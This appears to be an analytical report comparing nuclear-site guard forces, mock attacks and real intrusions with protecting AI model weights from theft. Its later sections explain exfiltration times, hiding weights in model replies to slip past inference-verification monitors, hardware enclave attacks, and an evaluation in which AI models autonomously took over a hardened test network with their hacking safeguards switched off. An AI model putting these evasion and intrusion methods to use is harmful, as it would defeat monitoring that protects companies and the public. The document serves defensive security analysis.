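Expensive equipment can pay for itself quickly because a guard post costs so much to fill. If each guard cost $150,000 a year, one post would cost $730,000 a year. A remotely operated weapon that cost $2 million and replaced one post would pay for itself in under three years, ignoring maintenance. DOE's *Protection Program Operations* (2016) required sites upgrading their security to compare technology with guards over the technology's whole life. Sites with Category I or II material had to use alternatives to manpower so that armed officers could concentrate on protecting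 the material.

### What decides the fight?

A site's operator still has to know whether its 20 guards would win. The probability that they would, called the probability of neutralization (PN), depends on numbers and weapons, whether the guards have cover, and whether they arrive together.

A simple model shows how much each of these matters. Suppose four guards meet four attackers, and everyone still fighting is equally likely to cause the next casualty. The chance that the next casualty is an attacker is then

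guards ÷ (guards + attackers)

Following every possible sequence until one side has nobody left gives the guards a PN of 0.50, as expected for equal sides. A fifth guard raises it to 0.72.

If cover halves the rate at which attackers hit the guards, the number of attackers counts half as much in the formula. Four guards then have a PN of 0.81, so in this fight cover raises PN more than an extra guard would. Weapons that doubled the guards' rate of hits would have the same effect.

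Arriving separately is very costly. If two guards fight first and the other two turn up only after that fight is over, the second pair usually faces most of the original attackers:

| Four guards against four attackers | In the open | Behind cover |
|---|---|---|
| All four arrive together | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Two arrive, then two more | 0.26 | 0.60 |

A site with four guards on duty may therefore have a much weaker defence than the number suggests. A fast average response time can also be misleading if it comes from two guards who arrive early and lose the fight.

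This is close to the kind of crude model that Sandia's course calls discredited. Real attackers can take cover too, split up, or give up after their first losses. A computer simulation can allow for some of this by giving each person a position, a weapon and a view of the building. Analysts run the simulated attack many times, and PN is the share of runs that the guards win.

### Ten guards in a simulated plant

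*Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility* (Cipiti, Parks and colleagues, 2020) describes such a simulation, run at Sandia for a hypothetical plant that recovers uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant had ten guards on every shift: two patrolling outside, two patrolling inside, two at the entrance, two in the alarm station and two in a reaction team that needed 90 seconds to get ready. Two police officers could arrive after ten minutes.

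The guards had access to rifles, shotguns and submachine guns, and faced four to eight attackers with assault rifles, machine guns and grenades. To save money, the researchers left out the alarmed double fence that such a site would normally need, so the first reliable alarm came at the wall of the building. They ran each version of the attack 100 times.

In the first scenario, outsiders tried to steal material from a basement vault. The vault took so long to break into that the whole attack lasted about 16 minutes, and the researchers chose containment. The guards surrounded the building and fought the attackers when they tried to leave. The guards won 93 percent of the runs against four or five attackers, 75 percent against six and 50 percent against seven.

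But the thieves got hold of the material in every run, so the same guards would have failed every time under a denial standard. The study did not consider what the thieves might do with the material while still inside. Against four attackers, an average of about three of the twelve guards and police died.

In another version, an employee had secretly moved material to a place that was easier to reach. This cut the attack to about seven minutes, which was too little time for the police to help. Against six attackers, the guards' success rate fell to 60 percent.

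The third scenario was sabotage, which took less than six minutes and required denial. The same ten guards stopped four saboteurs only about half the time, and they stopped larger groups less often.

The probability of interruption was 0.99 in all three scenarios, so more or better alarms of the same kind could not have raised it much. The guards were arriving in time and then losing. The researchers tried three sets of changes, each added to the one before, without hiring anyone. These are the percentages of runs that the guards won:

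| Site design | Theft with insider help: 4 / 6 / 8 attackers | Sabotage: 4 / 6 / 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 / 60 / 34 | about 50 / lower / lower |
| Second door at each emergency exit, guards take cover at once | 100 / 92 / 50 | 95 / 76 / 50 |
| Outside patrol moved indoors | 100 / 96 / 79 | 99 / 94 / 66 |
| Earlier detection, obstacles outside, hardened positions | 100 / 98 / 90 | at least 90 throughout |

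With only 100 runs each, differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the overall improvement is far too large for that.

The second doors did little for the sabotage defence on their own, because the delay was still too short for all the guards to assemble. The doors worked once the inside patrol moved straight to cover near the target instead of waiting for the reaction team. Moving the outside patrol indoors helped because attackers had ambushed and killed it in more than 90 percent of the runs. The last set of changes added radar and cameras to spot attackers 200 to 300 metres from the building, so that every guard could be in position before the attackers got in. As in the four-against-four model, the guards did much better when they fought together and from cover.

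DOE advised starting the fight as far from the target as possible, but under the doctrine, guards who went out to check a distant alarm were supposed to have a prepared position to fall back to and colleagues covering them with long-range weapons. Two guards on foot without either are mostly exposed to attack, so the fate of the outside patrol need not conflict with DOE's advice. A site that can't afford that support may do better with cameras outside and its guards indoors.

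Cipiti and colleagues also mention a rule of thumb that a site should have three guards for every attacker in its design basis threat. Armies often apply the ratio in reverse, assuming that attackers must outnumber a prepared defence by three to one. The simulations suggest that neither rule is a safe basis for staffing. Ten guards lost about half the time to four saboteurs, despite outnumbering them 2.5 to 1, but later won at least nine times in ten against eight.

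The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because the plant was invented, the researchers called their theft simulation "simplistic", and real attackers might change their plans after seeing new obstacles. The researchers tested a second route that avoided the hardened positions, and the guards still won at least 90 percent of those runs. When designing the upgrades, they also treated an 80 percent chance of the guards winning as good enough, which seems too low for protecting plutonium.

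### Requirements by strategy

The times below are only typical, because each site has to work out its own from its barriers and alarms.

| Strategy | Posts | Weapons and equipment | Response time | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Hardened positions on or near the target, with a few mobile teams | Machine guns, armoured vehicles, remotely operated weapons | Seconds to about two minutes | Almost always too late |
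| Denial of task | Within a short run of the target | Rifles, close-range weapons, extra barriers at the target | A few minutes, including time to win the fight | Useful only if the task is very long |
| Containment | Positions covering every exit, which guards may fill after the alarm | Rifles, vehicle barriers, a clear view of the way out | Several minutes, but before the thieves reach the nearest exit | Can strengthen the cordon |
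| Recapture | A reserve team that stays out of the first fight | Breaching tools, close-range weapons, covering fire | Minutes to hours, depending on what the attackers can do inside | A police or army team can make the assault if it knows the site |
| Recovery | Mobile teams | Fast vehicles, shared radio channels, radiation detectors | Immediate for pursuit, possibly weeks for a search | Essential |

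## What have exercises and real intrusions shown?

Calculations and simulations can only suggest how well a guard force would perform, so nuclear sites also stage mock attacks called force-on-force exercises, in which one team tries to reach a target and the site's guards try to stop it. A few sites have had real intruders too.

### How a mock attack works

The NRC has held force-on-force exercises at power reactors since 1991. In 2025, each inspection included two weeks at the plant. In the first week, inspectors toured the site and used a model of it to work through possible attacks. They then wrote attack plans aimed at the site's weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers had two weeks to rehearse before carrying out the plans in the second week at the plant.

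Both sides use guns that fire blanks and laser beams, and electronic equipment registers the hits. The players can't blow up real doors, so controllers tell them what each simulated explosion has done. A second set of guards stays out of the exercise to protect the plant as usual.

Before September 2001, plants often recruited the mock attackers from their own guards, other plants' guards or the state police. The attackers now have to meet NRC standards for fitness, tactics and firearms, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. But the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two attack teams, and two reactor owners manage the other. The attackers' managers therefore have some reason to want the defenders to win. The NRC relies on its inspectors and the military advisers to make sure the attackers are properly prepared.

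### What counts as a failure?

At a reactor, the attackers go after a target set, such as a steam pump and an electric pump. If they "destroy" both, the NRC calls the exercise ineffective. If they destroy only one before the guards stop them, the NRC calls it marginal. An exercise is indeterminate if a problem, such as a serious mistake by the controllers, makes it impossible to tell who would have won.

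The latest published results, for 2025, are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They cover 18 sites, including one of the two commercial fuel factories that handle Category I material:

| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |

Bad weather prevented two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding prevented a third.

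The guards lost two exercises in 2025, or 6 percent. They have lost eight since 2018, between zero and two each year. The share of sites that failed in 2025 may be higher, because each site normally faced two exercises. If the two defeats were at different sites, the share was 11 percent, close to Lyman's estimate of 5 to 10 percent a year.

Guards used to lose much more often. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and at 27 of them (47 percent) the mock attackers caused a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests. Plants had advance notice in both periods, so it can't explain the improvement since then, and the NRC has also made its mock attackers more formidable. The guards have probably become better, but plants have also had two decades to learn what the inspectors tend to test.

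The results are more useful for judging the industry than for judging any one plant. A guard force that would lose one attack in five would still win both of its exercises 64 percent of the time (0.8²), and its next inspection would be three years away.

All eight defeats led to "Green" findings, meaning that the NRC considered them of very low security significance. This seems strange, since the attackers had achieved everything they set out to do. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff argued that time-outs and simulated events can distort the outcome of an exercise. They wanted to stop issuing findings for lost exercises and to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had created a "win or lose" mindset.

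The commissioners agreed that exercise outcomes should be about "learning and correcting any weaknesses", according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Plants may well learn more from exercises they can lose without serious consequences. But the staff expected the annual report to stop including formal results, and without them the public could not tell whether guards were losing more often.

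### Does it matter that guards know an attack is coming?

Guards who know the date of an exercise can rest beforehand, check their radios and watch the screens closely. At the invented site with three finish lines, an extra 30 seconds spent checking a camera was enough for denial of access to fail. Guards who expect an attack are much less likely to lose those 30 seconds.

The NRC replies that it gives notice for safety, and so that the plant can bring in two sets of guards. The safety reason is hard to argue with, since guards with loaded weapons might shoot people who staged a surprise mock attack. Smaller tests are easier to keep secret, and DOE has required unannounced tests in which guards respond to a single alarm.

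A plant also receives the attack plan in advance, because its staff need it to write the controllers' instructions. They can challenge anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The guards aren't supposed to see the plan, but it can leak.

In June 2003, the Department of Energy staged four mock attacks on its Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee to get realistic data for the site's security plan, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Two of the guards had been able to watch computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, so the data may have been worthless.

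Nine years later, an inspector at the same plant found a written test in a guard's patrol vehicle the night before guards were due to take it. Supervisors had already passed the questions and answers around. They denied any intention to cheat, but the Department of Energy's Inspector General found this hard to believe (*Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, 2012).

The NRC will let plants write the attack plans for their own tests, using targets and directions of attack that the agency chooses, and will review the plans. Its staff also plan to limit how many of the attackers' possible capabilities one exercise can combine, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. They argue that the limit will keep exercises challenging but reasonable for a private guard force.

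In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the exercises that plants will run themselves after 2028 to a professional wrestling match. The comparison is harsh, but the NRC itself lists three protections against conflicts of interest that it doesn't use when it observes a plant's own exercise: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and NRC-written attack plans. The commissioners have told the staff to plan for any unintended consequences of giving up the equipment and the attackers.

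### What is public about DOE's results?

DOE doesn't publish how often its guards win exercises. Its inspectors choose each mock attack from a catalogue that the site's own analysts wrote and a federal official approved.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the defenders lost more than half the time, according to people who had run the tests. In one, Navy SEALs "stole" enough material for several nuclear weapons from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Rocky Flats has since closed, so the failure rate may be long out of date, and outsiders can't check it because the exact number is classified.

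Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that a list of failures would help attackers choose a target. The NRC addresses this by publishing totals but not details. That would be harder for DOE, which has so few sites with Category I material that even a total might help attackers. So most of what the public knows about how DOE's guards perform comes from auditors and one embarrassing break-in.

### What guards told GAO in 2005

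GAO interviewed 105 randomly chosen guards at five DOE sites with Category I material, though its results don't necessarily represent all the guards at those sites. Almost all said they knew what to do in an attack, and 65 rated their force's readiness as high. Their fitness and equipment mostly met DOE's rules.

But 74 of the guards were not at all confident of defeating the larger group of attackers that DOE had started planning for in 2004. Many also thought their training was poor. Of the 84 who remembered taking part in a force-on-force exercise, 38 considered it unrealistic. Some said that safety rules stopped them from running up stairs, climbing fences or breaking the speed limit in patrol vehicles. At one site, guards could no longer practise on a roof that would have given them a big advantage.

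A 2004 DOE review found that the average guard was likely to take part in an exercise only once every four to six years. Sixty of the guards who spoke to GAO remembered doing so within the past year. Nobody could check how often guards took part, because DOE did not require sites to record who did.

Of the 105 guards, 66 also said they couldn't always depend on their radios. They mainly blamed poor reception in parts of the site and unreliable batteries. Security officials replied that they were improving the radios and that guards also had telephones and pagers. But a phone call usually reaches one person, while everyone on a radio channel can hear that the attackers have changed direction.

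### Lawrence Livermore, April 2008

Poor communication was also one of the problems when DOE's independent inspectors staged an attack at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The target was the Superblock, the building that held the laboratory's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The site's strategy was denial of task.

The inspectors gave the guard force the lowest possible rating. The guards had done well in individual qualification tests but fought badly as a team. They did not go to the fighting positions in the site's plan, and their commanders could not direct them effectively. An armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, which the plan treated as essential, had many technical problems. GAO did not reveal whether the attackers would have got the plutonium.

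The laboratory could have discovered most of this itself. DOE required a full exercise every year, but the site had not held one since December 2006. Managers tested how quickly guards could reach the machine gun and move it into position, but not how well it would work in an attack. Guards could not practise with it at the nearby range because of environmental concerns.

Federal oversight did not make up for this. The laboratory told the local federal office that it had completed all required tests of its essential defences, including the gun, but left out the results. Six months before the inspection, that office had given the laboratory's security 100 percent satisfactory ratings.

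Officials from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) mainly blamed a lack of training. A new contractor had also taken over the laboratory in October 2007, which distracted managers and delayed the annual exercise. Some experienced employees had left because DOE planned to move the dangerous material elsewhere.

In the guards' defence, the controllers failed to tell the players about some simulated events, including explosions, and this may have affected the result. The guards then succeeded in four full exercises in August and November 2008. The extra practice raised their overtime by 30 percent and caused a $5.5 million budget shortfall, which NNSA covered.

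The guards' problems could be fixed quickly, but they could also return. Inspectors criticized the guards' training and command in 2002. The guards performed well in 2006, but less than two years later the same weaknesses had returned. A good result may be a poor guide to how the same force would perform a couple of years later.

DOE had let Livermore plan for fewer attackers than most of its other sites, arguing that money for upgrades was better spent on removing the material. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* argued that DOE had exempted Livermore because the laboratory couldn't meet the newer standards. DOE's reasoning was sensible for the long term, but it depended on guards being able to protect the material until it was removed.

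### Y-12, July 2012

In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three peace activists broke into Y-12 and reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it and splashed it with human blood, as Huotari (2012) reported. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) gives the order of events but no clock times:

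| What the intruders did | What the guards did |
|---|---|
| Cut the outermost of three fences around the building | Alarms sounded at once, but nobody went promptly to check. The fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. |
| Started on the next fence | A guard inside the building used a movable camera, which showed the intruders, but did not notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. |
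| Cut the last fence, defaced the building and hit its wall with a hammer | Guards mistook them for maintenance workers. |
| Walked up to a patrol vehicle and surrendered | The first guard to arrive had been answering a phone call in the vehicle and had not seen them. The guard got out but did not draw a weapon or secure the area. |
| Wandered about and took things from their backpacks | A supervisor arrived and took control. A lieutenant then locked down the whole protected area. |

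The sensors detected the intruders at the outermost fence, where planners would want the first alarm. But the alarms were of little use because nobody recognized that they were real. A DOE assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders at Y-12, but it had looked only at the alarm system.

The guards had some reason to doubt the alarms. False alarms were a known problem, and guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. They also told investigators that workers sometimes arrived at night without warning, although managers said there was a process for approving such work.

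The Inspector General found "multiple system failures on several levels". One contractor maintained the cameras and alarms, while another employed the guards. Managers did not classify the cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Federal officials knew about the backlog but believed they could not intervene while the contractor had a temporary substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. The guard contractor had also cut patrols to save money. DOE's security office reached similar conclusions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

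The first guard to arrive lost his job. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* defends him as the one who apprehended the activists. The Inspector General's account of his behaviour is damning, but POGO was right that he did not deserve all the blame, because the intruders had crossed three fences before he got there.

Denial of task failed against the activists because no guard stopped them before they finished what they had come to do. They never got to the uranium, but they hadn't tried to enter the building. One official defended an earlier decision to leave out an extra barrier around the building by citing its own security features. Those features might well have delayed thieves for a long time, but the delay would have been useful only if the guards had realized they were under attack.

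### Pelindaba, November 2007

Around midnight on November 7, 2007, four armed men got through an electrified fence at Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre near Pretoria, and disabled part of the security system. The site stored highly enriched uranium from South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons. Cameras recorded the men, but apparently nobody was watching the screens.

The men broke into the emergency control centre, where staff discovered them. The intruders shot and wounded an emergency officer, then escaped before guards could catch them, leaving behind the computer they had tried to take. By most accounts they had been on the site for about 45 minutes. A second armed group tried to get in elsewhere that night but fled when a guard opened fire.

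Nobody in authority seems to have recognized the break-in until the men were inside a building. The perimeter kept out the second group, but the four men in the first group got through it both on the way in and on the way out. The uranium was safe, but there is no public evidence that either group tried to reach it. If the four men had been carrying uranium when they left, containment would have failed too.

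Necsa, the state company that runs the site, said the attackers had technical knowledge of the site's security systems, and suspended several security staff. South African officials treated the incident as an attempted burglary. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in January 2008 and found no evidence that the attackers had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas. That finding is reassuring about the uranium, but it doesn't explain why two armed groups would attack a nuclear site on the same night to steal a computer. South Africa has not published a full account of who the attackers were or what they wanted.

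### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Researchers would need a reasonable number of real attacks on nuclear material to estimate how often guards defeat them. The intrusions at Y-12 and Pelindaba don't count as such attacks, because neither group is known to have tried to reach the uranium.

Strong defences probably deter some would-be thieves, who would be risking their lives, so the lack of attacks may be partly a success of the present system. But few groups may have wanted to try in the first place. Y-12 also failed to deter the three activists who entered it carrying a hammer, even though it had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

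The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* makes the more modest claim that the exercises, along with good training and a skilled guard force, should prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to the design basis threat. That seems reasonable for guards who know they are under attack. The guards at Y-12 had alarms, cameras and armoured vehicles, but when they heard hammering on an ordinary night, they thought it was maintenance.

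## How does theft change when the target can be copied?

After the break-in at Y-12, officials could check that the uranium was still in its building. The same check would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

### What the thief gets

A model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, are mostly stored in data centres, buildings full of the specialized chips that train and run AI. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting these buildings, that some researchers still had weights on their laptops too, but expected companies to scale this back.

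A machine needs a model's weights in its memory to answer customers, so the weights of a popular model may be on thousands of machines at once. NNSA could make its plutonium easier to guard by moving it into fewer vaults, but a company can't reduce the number of machines holding its weights nearly as much without serving fewer customers.

Somebody without the weights would have to repeat the training to reproduce them. For GPT-4, that training reportedly cost $78 million, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The weights may reveal that architecture. The thief can also strip out the model's safety training, as Thiergart points out, and the company can't see how anyone uses the stolen copy.

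### A theft with nothing missing

A uranium plant might discover a theft when its stock comes up 0.6 kg short. Copying a file of model weights leaves the company's original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft. A log of who read the file might reveal it, if the intruder hasn't altered the log.

A search for stolen weights also has no clear end, because police who seize a drive can't tell whether the thief has already made other copies. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

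A thief stealing model weights may be in another country throughout the theft, where the guards can't surround them. Closing the gates doesn't stop a copy from leaving over the network.

An owner may still be able to recognize a stolen copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a short code in one layer of a small model to record where and when that copy was made. The code survived further training, though the researchers didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. As with the isotopes in seized uranium, the owner could use it to identify which site had leaked, but not to get the model back.

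### How long does copying take?

Take an illustrative model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte. It fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes. The last column below shows the time if the thief first shrinks the file to an eighth of its size:

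| Speed of the connection | Full size | One eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days |

Companies already compress models to run them faster. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief can compress a model much further, because he can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. They cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining, the model scored 54.9 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent before compression.

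A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers gave it much less retraining. They also found signs that larger models lose less when compressed, but they didn't run full tests on one. Defenders can therefore reasonably fear eightfold compression, but nobody has shown that it would work on a model with a trillion parameters.

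An employee doesn't need the network to steal model weights. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and would fill in 17 minutes if it writes a gigabyte a second. The drive gives off no radiation, so the exit detectors that might catch a plutonium thief wouldn't pick it up.

By either route, the theft is complete once the first usable copy is outside the boundary. If the company cuts the connection when 90 percent of the weights have been transferred, the thief has 900 gigabytes but no working model. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. That seems right, but the thief might come back for the rest.

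### Which alarms still come in time?

Suppose a remote thief has to break into a hypothetical company's office network, reach a machine that holds the weights and send them out. The first two steps take several hours each. An alarm at the start of each step works 30 percent of the time for the break-in, 50 percent for reaching the machine and 90 percent for sending the weights out. The security team needs an hour to investigate and cut the connection.

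At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer finishes long before the hour is up, so the third and best alarm comes after the critical detection point. Only the first two alarms count, and the probability of interruption (PI) is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. At 1 gigabit a second, the third alarm also counts, and PI rises to 0.965. But if the thief shrinks the file to an eighth of its size, the transfer at that same speed takes 17 minutes, and PI drops back to 0.65.

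The company could instead have software cut the connection within seconds. The third alarm would then be timely at any speed in the table, but a false alarm might cut off paying customers.

Slowing the transfer helps only if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a careful thief has a 0.1 percent chance of being caught on any given day, which adds up to only 9 percent over 93 days. If the daily chance were 1 percent, the 93-day total would be 61 percent.

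### Capping what leaves the building

Brown and colleagues call limits on outgoing data one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The limit has to cover the whole system. If 10,000 servers each hold the weights, each could send out a different ten-thousandth of the file. Even at 1 megabit a second per server, a thief would have the whole file in 13 minutes.

A company also can't set the limit at zero, because it has to send replies to its customers. An intruder who controls the servers might hide pieces of the weights in those replies. Brown and colleagues imagine a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 100 million daily users, in which the thief secretly runs 200,000 of the accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Their estimates imply these times:

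| What the model sends to customers | Full size | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |

A company therefore gains a lot of time by keeping weights on servers that can send only text. The last column probably overstates what a thief could do. In the closest test, compressing the small model about 28 times cut its score from 56.5 to 48.4, where guessing would score about 25.

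A company can also check its model's replies for hidden data. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had a trusted server repeat requests with the same seed and compare the results. Replies that carry hidden data won't match. Rounding errors sometimes cause mismatches in honest replies too, and a thief can hide data in those differences.

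For a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the hidden data a thief could send to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. If a company sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief who first shrank the file eightfold would need about 25 days.

Turning such a check into a workable alarm is harder. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried a simple alarm based on the earlier rule. It went off for almost every series of honest replies and missed thieves who didn't know the seed. Their method, which adds up weak evidence across many replies, detected those thieves after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, and never went off for honest replies.

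Thieves who knew the seed and sent data slowly sometimes escaped detection. On one model, they could send 0.03 bits per token for 250 replies without setting off the alarm. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need almost three years to produce that many, or a little over four months if the thief had first compressed the file to an eighth of its size.

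### A stolen drive and a running machine

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a short secret number. If an employee walks out with an encrypted drive and the key is on another system, the employee has all the data but can't read it. Guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible, so the thief has to steal the key too. The company can make that harder by ensuring that no one person has access to both the drive and the key.

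The key needs careful protection because it is small. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief could hide a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or a dozen pages of text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop leaks of small secrets. Where possible, a company should therefore keep the keys to its stored weights away from the servers that answer customers.

A running machine, however, has to decrypt the weights to use them. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Chipmakers sell a defence called confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with keys that the operating system never has.

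The hardware also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The company can keep the key to the weights elsewhere and release it only to a machine whose report is correct.

Confidential computing, which protects model weights from other software on the machine, has improved quickly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips encrypted data on its way to the chip but not in the chip's own memory or on the direct links between chips. The next generation encrypts data in both places. An error in the approved software could still leak the weights.

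### Can the hardware resist someone standing beside it?

In 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke this protection on Intel and AMD processors. To use their attack, TEE.fail, an attacker must fit a small device to the server's memory, as SecurityWeek reported. The attack can extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports, including ones that support Nvidia's system. A company might therefore send the key that decrypts its weights to a machine with a forged report.

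The attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, though the attacker also needs control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Chipmakers usually respond that such attacks need physical access, which Bruce Schneier, the blog's author, calls "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

In September 2026, a second group, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), showed in *DDRop* that attackers can do more than read memory. They built a device that they could install in minutes and that makes a server keep using old data without detecting the error. On Intel's system, this also let them forge attestation reports.

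Despite these results, the hardware is still useful against a hacker abroad, who can't plug anything into the server, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. But fixing the weakness behind the 2025 attacks requires new processors, so for now the encryption depends partly on the guards. An intruder who needed three minutes at the server would finish before guards with a 200-second response arrived, unless an alarm sounded before the intruder reached it. An authorised technician might not set off an alarm at all.

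### Hackers and burglars in one timeline

Someone who fits a device to a server and then sends the weights out over the network is using both a physical and a network route. Security planners have usually analysed the two separately, but nuclear laboratories have tried to analyse them together.

Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, extended Sandia's EASI method to cover intruders who hack a site's alarms and locks before breaking in. In the approach they preferred, analysts work out how well the physical defences would perform with the hacked equipment switched off, then combine that with the chance that the network resists the hackers:

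PE = 1 − (1 − physical effectiveness) × (1 − network effectiveness)

At the invented nuclear site with three finish lines, guards have a 0.98 chance of interrupting thieves before they finish packing. Suppose one network controls the fence and door alarms. If hackers switch both off, the vault alarm comes too late and the physical effectiveness is 0. If the network resists 90 percent of hackers, PE against thieves who hack first is 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90. That is below 0.98, so thieves do better by hacking first. If the network resists 99 percent, PE rises to 0.99 and they do better by breaking in without hacking.

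Gordon and Wyss concluded that a site has to balance the two kinds of security, since attackers will target whichever is weaker. Their formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes thieves give up after a failed hack. They could still break in, which would lower the result from 0.90 to 0.88.

The alternative they tested multiplies each hacked alarm's chance of detection by the chance that the network holds. The result here is 0.95, which is a worse estimate because it treats all the alarms as slightly weaker, when they are actually either working or off. Neither version would work for weights, because in the model hacking takes no time and the attack ends when the intruder reaches the target, before any weights are transferred.

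In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (2013), MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe PACRAT, software that times attacks across both physical and network routes. It treats rooms and parts of a computer network as places on one map. To move between them, an attacker must get past safeguards such as a lock or a firewall, each with its own delay and chance of detection. The simulated attacker moves stealthily until the first alarm and then hurries, and the defenders win if they respond before the attacker finishes.

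The team tested the method on sabotage, where the attacker had to open a switch at an electrical substation, and on theft, where the attacker also had to get an object out. The method could handle data theft the same way, with the transfer as the last step. One site was safer than its operators had thought, because its alarms and door locks ran on separate systems.

The inputs are hard to estimate. MacDonald and colleagues had decades of tests on fences and doors, but little data on how long a firewall delays an attacker or how often it detects one. Such figures may never be as stable as those for a door. A door takes time to cut through on every attempt, but a hacker who has found a software flaw can use it again almost instantly.

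### AI models on the remote route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has now measured one such time. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had AI models attack a simulated company network. Security specialists had hardened the network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run without human help, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

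The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to reach the administrator's account in the research section. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. At that price, a thief could attack 100 companies for about $17,000.

The test was easier than a real theft. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to keep the models from hacking, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Some of the usual Windows protections were off. The models also didn't have to send a terabyte of data out of the network. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms.

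Fifteen hours is much longer than the hour that the invented company's team needs, so a real team could have stopped many of these attacks if it had noticed them early. But defenders can't count on early detection. US government testers recently broke deep into the networks of two critical infrastructure organizations, and only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organizations are too few to give a detection rate, but both networks were real and had people monitoring them.

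The models still can't break some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes its tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A well-defended AI company might be closer to the "Elite" challenges.

But any delay a company writes into its timeline may soon be out of date. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into AISI's network, while GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third of that time.

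## Which response strategy fits model weights?

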